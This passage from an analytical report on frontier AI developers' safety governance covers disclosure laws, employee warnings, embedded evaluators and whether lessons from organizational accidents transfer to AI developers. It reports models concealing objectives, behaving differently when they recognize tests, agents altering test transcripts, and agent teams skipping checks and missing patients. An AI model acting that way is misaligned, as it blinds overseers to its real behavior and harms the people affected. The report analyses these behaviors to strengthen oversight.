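| EU code of practice, for developers that sign it | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where these would help manage severe risks | The full framework, a report on each model, and reports of serious incidents | The model report is due by launch; incident reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
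| California's SB 53 | The framework, and a report with each new frontier model that summarizes its risk assessment and any outside testing | Reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of the risks from models used internally | 15 days for an incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; usually every three months for internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | The framework | Reports of safety incidents | 72 hours for an incident |
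| US securities law, for listed companies | Material risks, the number of employees, material cyber incidents and changes of top executives | Whatever investigators demand | Quarterly and annual reports; four business days for certain events |

None of these rules requires a developer to publish how many people or chips it gives to safety. The EU code comes closest. It requires developers to devote adequate resources to managing severe risks and to describe in their framework who is responsible for those risks. But the full framework goes to the EU's AI Office, not to the public. The AI Office can ask for more detail, so its officials are best placed to notice a shortage of resources, but they may be unable to tell anyone else.

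California's incident reports are also confidential. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary without naming companies, which would show whether incidents were becoming more common across the industry but not which developer was getting worse. The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. The July break-in might not have qualified, because nobody was hurt, and the category for models that deceive their developer excludes behavior that a test was designed to provoke. The law also defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it, so a capable model trained more efficiently might not need a release report.

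Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about a material risk, so Anthropic's statements about safety now carry some legal weight, though the risk of a lawsuit can also make them vague. A listed company must promptly announce that its finance chief has left, but usually not that its head of safety has, unless that person is among its top executives. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) notes that Nasdaq will treat the company as a "controlled company." Nasdaq does not require such companies to have a majority of independent directors, so investors should check whether Anthropic uses that exemption.

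### Warnings from employees

Employees can see nearly every sign in the table. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the report, these models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

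OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

This report is more informative about the models than about the organizations. Staff who openly debate whether to release a model are doing what investigators wished more people at NASA had done. "Many" is also hard to interpret, because even 50 worried people would be less than 1 percent of a company of 5,300. Published results from an anonymous survey, repeated every six months with the same questions, would show whether fear was spreading and whether staff trusted their managers to act on warnings.

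Barkett and colleagues propose placing former employees' accounts on a single timeline with framework revisions and competitive events. They mention the former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders. Agreement among such accounts is weaker evidence when the accounts aren't independent, and people who worked together and left over similar worries have probably discussed them. Specific claims are therefore more useful than a general loss of confidence. For example, Saunders told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models. An investigator could check this claim against the company's records.

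The number of public warnings also depends on how safe people feel giving them. In May 2024 OpenAI dropped exit agreements that put departing employees' vested shares at risk if they criticized the company. More criticism after that might mean only that people were freer to speak. Silence could mean that people see few problems or that they are afraid to speak.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to employees who use it, and report to officers and directors every quarter.

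Other people have less protection. An ordinary engineer who happens to find a problem, as someone at OpenAI did in May 2026, may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. Federal securities law protects people who report fraud against investors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can pay them 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in a large case. But that law doesn't cover reports of a dangerous practice that the company has described honestly. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower protections have also covered reports of violations of the AI Act.

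SB 53 does not name journalists or outside evaluators among the people an employee may tell. This gap matters because of OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers, one of whom says the company cited his communication with METR. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that the dismissals show the danger of relying on developers to supervise themselves. Whatever the facts of that case, a cautious employee would want written permission before answering an evaluator's questions.

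### What embedded assessors may see and publish

In the fullest version of the idea, embedded assessors are outside evaluators with employee-like access. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to such access in September 2026, and Sam Altman then promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the purpose is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a developer's systems and the developer's own. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work at Anthropic and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

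This improves on earlier review terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic could have vetoed their whole review, although it made no redactions.

In November, OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with four organizations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms for two of them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms for the others.

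| Assessor | What its staff may see | Limits on what it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, much as an employee would | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
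| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

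Transluce acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may take part, but does not pay them. Transluce can complain directly to the board's safety committee. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, so it will learn things about internal models that the public will not.

The tightest restrictions apply to conversations with staff. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organizations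 seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but if the problem is an organizational weakness, such as a backlog of unanswered objections, it would let a company clear the backlog just before anyone read about it.

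METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows what outsiders can learn from access to unpublished material. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

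The difference mattered because a doubling was relevant to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). On November 10 Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

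Anthropic's public wording in August sounded more certain than the private version, on a point where certainty favored the company. The wording was literally accurate if the factor was 1.97, and a short summary always leaves out some uncertainty. But METR (2026) had already found a similar weakness in Anthropic's February report. METR judged the evidence inadequate, partly because the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative answer, though it agreed that the risk was very low. These two findings suggest that outsiders should not accept such summaries without checking them, even when the conclusions are sound.

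METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, and METR could still publish its main conclusions. But readers outside the two organizations can't check how METR reached them and have to trust METR instead.

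Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, too socially close to Anthropic's staff and too dependent on the company's permission. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, but its criticism of the August report is evidence that it can still disagree in public. The objection about permission is harder to answer, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank can't refuse access to its government examiners. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators to have funding from outside the developer and access that doesn't depend on its cooperation.

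Most of this work also concerns the models and largely leaves out the signs of organizational decline. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors examine the whole organization, including by reviewing its governance records and how it allocates computing power, and by interviewing staff. It also suggests an extra review after a major change or serious incident. A large reorganization could trigger such a review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) could be a starting point, because METR assessed several companies at once and intends to repeat this periodically, which would provide the baseline that most of the signs lack.

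An embedded assessor could add a few organizational figures to such a report without revealing training methods. These could include the share of required tests that staff finished before each release decision, the number of days testers had with the final version, the share of written safety objections that received an answer, and the number of safety tasks with no named owner. Each figure would be more useful in a second report, when readers could compare it with the first.

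## Where do lessons from organizational accidents fail to fit AI developers?

Counting unfinished tests or unanswered objections is useful only if AI developers fail in roughly the same ways as airlines, refineries and space agencies. Safety researchers have made a serious case that they do, but AI developers differ from those organizations in ways that make some lessons from past accidents less applicable.

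### The case for the comparison

Barkett and colleagues argue that a developer can complete every safety process it has and still drift toward disaster. They find four mechanisms of this drift in the Challenger disaster, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 737 MAX crashes, and see all four at AI developers. Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, creates production pressure. Each model that passes its benchmarks and causes no catastrophe makes people more confident about the next one. Division of labor keeps warnings from the people who decide on releases, as it did at NASA. And developers write, run and enforce their own safety tests, much as Boeing's employees did certification work for the FAA.

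At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, and confusing instrument readings led the operators to misjudge the state of the reactor. Barkett and colleagues connect this to years of informal workarounds, in which operators had grown used to handling minor faults without reporting them because they could not treat every one as a crisis. The staff who let OpenAI's hacking test continue in June 2026 may have had a similar problem.

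Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies of oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found these dynamics in every industry. But the review collected studies that had applied the concept of normalized deviance, so it is better evidence of how widely the pattern occurs than of how often. Their claim that AI developers are worse off is weaker. They argue that mechanisms that appeared singly in the past now appear together, but by their own account, NASA had both production pressure and false confidence before the Challenger launch.

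Kroll and colleagues argue that people wrongly treat AI as an alien technology for which they must reinvent safety. One of their examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Its makers were overconfident about the design, and operators and regulators discounted early incidents. Ordinary safety engineering explains this case well. It also explains a 2016 crash, discussed by Dobbe, in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a truck crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Investigators found that the system could not recognize a crossing truck and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods.

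Barkett and colleagues concede they have no direct proof of drift at AI developers. Resignations and revised safety policies are consistent with normalization of deviance, but also with companies learning under difficult conditions. The full record of how an organization drifted usually becomes available only after a disaster.

### Rich companies under pressure

NASA's shuttle budget shrank in the years before the Columbia accident, whereas leading AI developers have raised large sums. Anthropic (2026) announced that its November share sale raised about $93.5 billion, or $119.5 billion including a private sale to business partners such as Google and Nvidia. The company also had positive free cash flow of about $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), which attributes an $80 billion accounting loss mostly to revaluing convertible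 notes.

Tully counts $630 billion in Anthropic's contracts with computing suppliers, 70 percent of which the company cannot cancel. Many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases as of June. The contracts Anthropic cannot cancel are therefore worth about 40 times what its customers have promised to spend. The company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

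OpenAI is less financially secure. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) relays a report that the company will use up $45 billion in cash this year. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a reported November funding round that would last about three months at that rate. Like NASA in the shuttle years, OpenAI has to keep persuading outsiders to pay for an expensive program.

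Frontier AI developers have not had years of shrinking budgets, but that does not remove production pressure. The 737 MAX and ValuJet crashes also happened without such a decline. Observers should therefore look for different warning signs. Staff cuts and savings targets were warning signs at the British Ministry of Defence, but a growing developer may never show them, even if its testers have half the time they need.

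Computing power also deserves more attention than accident researchers have given it. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026, three times what it spent on personnel. British guidance on reorganizations focuses on people and their workloads. An assessor who applied it to an AI developer might approve a change that kept every safety researcher but took away half their chips.

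### No safe standard to drift from

Normalization of deviance requires settled norms to deviate from, and AI developers have few. Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, and NASA's engineers could recover the boosters after a flight and measure O-ring damage. By contrast, nobody has established how low a model's rate of deceiving users must be for it to be safe to release. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between nuclear technology and AI, includes opaque models and potentially ambiguous safety goals among the problems that set AI regulation apart.

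Barkett and colleagues think the lack of a mature standard makes drift more dangerous, because whatever companies commonly do becomes the standard. This is plausible, but the lack of a standard also makes their theory harder to test, because a developer can defend as state of the art any common practice that a critic calls drift. An observer can check whether a developer has kept its earlier promises, but a company that promised very little can keep its word and still be careless.

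The Challenger case may fit AI developers better than the Boeing case does, which also weakens the contrast with past cases. The shuttle was a new design too, and NASA's engineers had to decide how much booster damage was acceptable without a long record to guide them. This was difficult partly because they had no good standard.

Without a settled standard, full compliance with a procedure proves little, because the procedure may omit the important test. Lessons about handling disagreement apply better to AI developers, because a manager can require a written answer to an engineer's objection without knowing in advance what kind of failure the engineer will find.

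### A hazard that can react to tests

A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, unlike cold rubber, which stiffens whether or not anyone is testing it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behavior. The company added that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline as a result."

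Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80 percent of tests, testers will see misbehavior in 1 percent of all tests. If its successor misbehaves just as often in real use but recognizes 96 percent of tests, they will see misbehavior in only 0.2 percent. The company could finish every test on time and report a fivefold improvement even though behavior in real use had not improved.

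Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognized official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. Researchers discovered this by measuring emissions on the road. AI developers can similarly compare a model's test results with its behavior in ordinary use, but the model may also behave differently there if it detects monitoring. An AI developer also may not know that its model behaves differently under test, whereas Volkswagen's engineers knew what they had built.

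In Dobbe's account of system safety, people who control a hazardous process need a goal, a means of acting, a way to observe the process and an accurate understanding of how it works. Concealment by a model interferes with observation, and each new model can make the developer's understanding out of date. Existing theory identifies these problems, but the inspection methods of older industries do not fix them.

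The pace of change also makes fixed review schedules less useful. British guidance suggests reviewing a reorganization after six months to a year, but OpenAI launched three models in September 2026 alone. If alarms then rose by half, a reviewer would struggle to tell whether the reorganization or the new models had caused the increase. A review after the next major release would reduce this problem. Barkett and colleagues recommend that the safety evidence for each more capable generation of models not depend on how earlier ones performed.

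### Openness about catastrophe

NASA's managers considered the loss of a shuttle extremely unlikely, whereas Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Nolan reports that Anthropic's share prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 pages of the prospectus cover risks, compared with 38 in SpaceX's. Anthropic also acknowledges in the prospectus that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

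Openness about catastrophic risk is an advantage. An employee at Anthropic only has to persuade a manager that a particular result makes a catastrophe more likely, because the company already accepts that one is possible. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, and neither NASA nor Boeing had anything similar, although Mowshowitz judges that the trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body.

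But a company has little to lose by listing a risk, since investors have trouble suing over a danger it warned them about. Barkett and colleagues observe that talking about safety is part of some developers' commercial identity, and argue that awareness does not prevent drift if the organization's incentives stay the same. Leaders can also be aware of risks in general but not know about a specific warning, as happened with the OpenAI leaders who handled the July 5 outage.

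Expecting a problem can make warnings about it easier to dismiss, as it did for NASA's booster engineers. A developer that expects every new model to show some deception could make the same mistake. It could guard against this by writing down, before testing begins, how much deception would stop a release.

### One careful company among several

NASA had no competitor that would launch a shuttle if NASA waited, but if an AI developer delays a dangerous model, a rival may release a similar one. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a severe accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is then 9.6 percent. If one developer cuts its own risk by 90 percent, the overall risk falls only to 7.9 percent, a reduction of about 17 percent. The reduction is smaller if customers move to a more reckless rival.

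Mowshowitz, in his reading of Anthropic's filing, describes the company's core plan as using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this does not work. This suggests strong pressure, and a company with that belief will find it hard to slow the research that most needs care.

Aviation has dealt with a similar problem through regulation. Boeing and Airbus compete fiercely, but neither can sell an airliner for passenger service until regulators certify it. Certification can fail, as it did with the 737 MAX, but requiring it of both companies at least keeps a careful one from losing customers to a competitor that skips the process.

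The American nuclear industry also tried cooperation. After Three Mile Island, plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts to inspect its members' plants. Operators had a selfish reason to take part, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Anthropic likewise warns investors that it could suffer from a serious incident involving another company's AI. But most American utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so they could share safety methods without helping a competitor. AI developers, which compete with one another, would have more reason to withhold theirs.

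### When there may be no second chance

Aviation became safe partly by investigating crashes. Kroll and colleagues quote an industry saying, "checklists are written in blood." Barkett and colleagues fear that a large enough AI failure could leave a society unable to recover, or investigators unable to work out what had happened. Either outcome would disrupt the usual cycle of accident, inquiry and reform.

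Kroll and colleagues reject this concern about existential risk, which they think draws attention away from the harm that existing systems cause. Without that concern, AI differs much less from other hazardous industries. But lost evidence is already a practical problem, even in accidents that don't threaten humanity. Agents altered small parts of some transcripts from the tests behind the July 2026 break-in.

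Many possible accidents would still leave a chance to learn. A stolen model or a break-in at another company could do great damage while leaving witnesses and investigators. Industries where a major accident would be intolerable also study close calls. Barkett and colleagues recommend a version of America's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and others can report mistakes without fear of punishment. They also recommend the premortem, in which staff imagine, before a release, that it has gone badly wrong and work out which decisions could have caused the failure.

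Methods drawn from organizational accidents help least if the most dangerous failures don't resemble the small ones. A weak model that escapes a test may leave obvious traces, while a more capable one may not. Developers therefore need evidence of safety before a dangerous step, even if every earlier model caused only minor trouble.

Nuclear liability law is harder to apply to AI developers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes scholars' interest in laws that make the plant operator liable, often limit the amount, and require insurance or a government guarantee. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Liability may make developers more careful about moderate accidents, but it adds little deterrent against an accident with damages many times greater than they could pay.

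### When the workers are AI agents

Accident researchers have studied employees who get tired, fear for their jobs and talk to one another. AI developers now give much of their work, including some of their safety research, to AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether agents also show diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave to others a problem they would have dealt with if alone.

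In one experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which of 100 intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Twenty-eight had it. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They had to choose between safety and cost, because treating the minimum of 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

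Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents using the same model. The researchers tried five Claude models and ran each arrangement about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the teams' programs missed about 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of about 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles without promoting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. A developer therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave just by testing one of them.

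Agents in teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. Adjusting for these three behaviors removed 84 percent of the single agent's advantage in the sepsis task. The explanation fit the news task less well.

Group chats and mutual review did not reliably close the gap. In the sepsis task, telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close it either. Elon Musk describes a similar arrangement among people at xAI. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. When agents running on Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation also helped.

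This is better evidence than an accident inquiry can provide, because the researchers changed the organization while keeping the model and the task the same. But they used artificial tasks and only Claude models, and Anthropic's fellowship program supported the work. They also started with models that behave acceptably alone. Naming a safety lead would do little good if that agent concealed problems or had the same blind spots as the rest of the team. The experiment also doesn't show how much a safety lead would help a team of people.

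### Can borrowed procedures do harm?

A slow approval process delays repairs as well as mistakes. Suppose a developer makes 100 changes a month to the limits on its agents, and 60 of those changes fix known weaknesses. If every change needs a ten-day review, each of those weaknesses stays open ten days longer. The review might still be worthwhile if it caught a disastrous change. But the developer could avoid most of the delay by letting staff tighten limits immediately and review the change afterward, while requiring approval before they loosen any.

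Paperwork can also create false confidence. Kroll and colleagues criticize "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals," including audits and documentation that cover only the model. AI developers are especially prone to this problem because the science of AI is immature. A nuclear safety case can draw on decades of data about steel and pumps, but a document about an AI model can have the same title and headings without comparable evidence. A busy executive may not notice the difference.

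Barkett and colleagues point out that more rules alone are unlikely to help, because drift can happen among people who follow the rules. Brundage and colleagues describe a scale of safety cultures that places "bureaucratic" organizations in the middle, above those that blame or deny but below those that actively look for hidden weaknesses. They want auditors to judge a developer by whether it looks for such weaknesses as well as by its policies.

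A developer could test a review procedure by planting faults for reviewers to find. If staff secretly added 20 known flaws to code or test reports and reviewers found eight, managers would know the review caught only 40 percent. That would be more informative than knowing that reviewers had signed every form. The planted flaws would need to resemble real ones, though, so the test could not cover kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

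### Which lessons transfer?

| Lesson | Does it transfer? | Reason or adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Give every safety task a named owner with authority | Yes | It also helped in teams of AI agents |
| Answer safety objections in writing | Yes | It works even when the failure is unfamiliar |
| Stop when required evidence is missing | Yes | Urgent repairs need a faster route |
| Study close calls | Yes, with limits | Reports should include odd behavior by models, and small failures may not resemble large ones |
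| Assess reorganizations beforehand | With changes | Count chips and testing time as well as people, and review the result after the next major release |
| Track leading indicators | With changes | Check whether the tests still work, and set new baselines when models change |
| Certify products independently | With changes | Standards must change as the science improves, and should bind competitors too |
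| Treat budget and staff cuts as the main warning | No, at a growing developer | Time, attention and computing power can run short while spending rises |
| Rely on a long record without accidents | No | The next model may be a different hazard |
| Wait for a disaster to show which rules are needed | No, for the worst risks | There may be no chance to apply the lesson |

Independent certification is the hardest of these lessons to classify, because it fits some safety functions better than others. People have protected valuable data from thieves for decades, so an outside inspector can already compare a developer's security with established practice. Inspectors have no comparable practice for deciding whether a model would deceive its users. A certificate that covered both could lead people to trust the alignment testing as much as the security work, without the same grounds for doing so.
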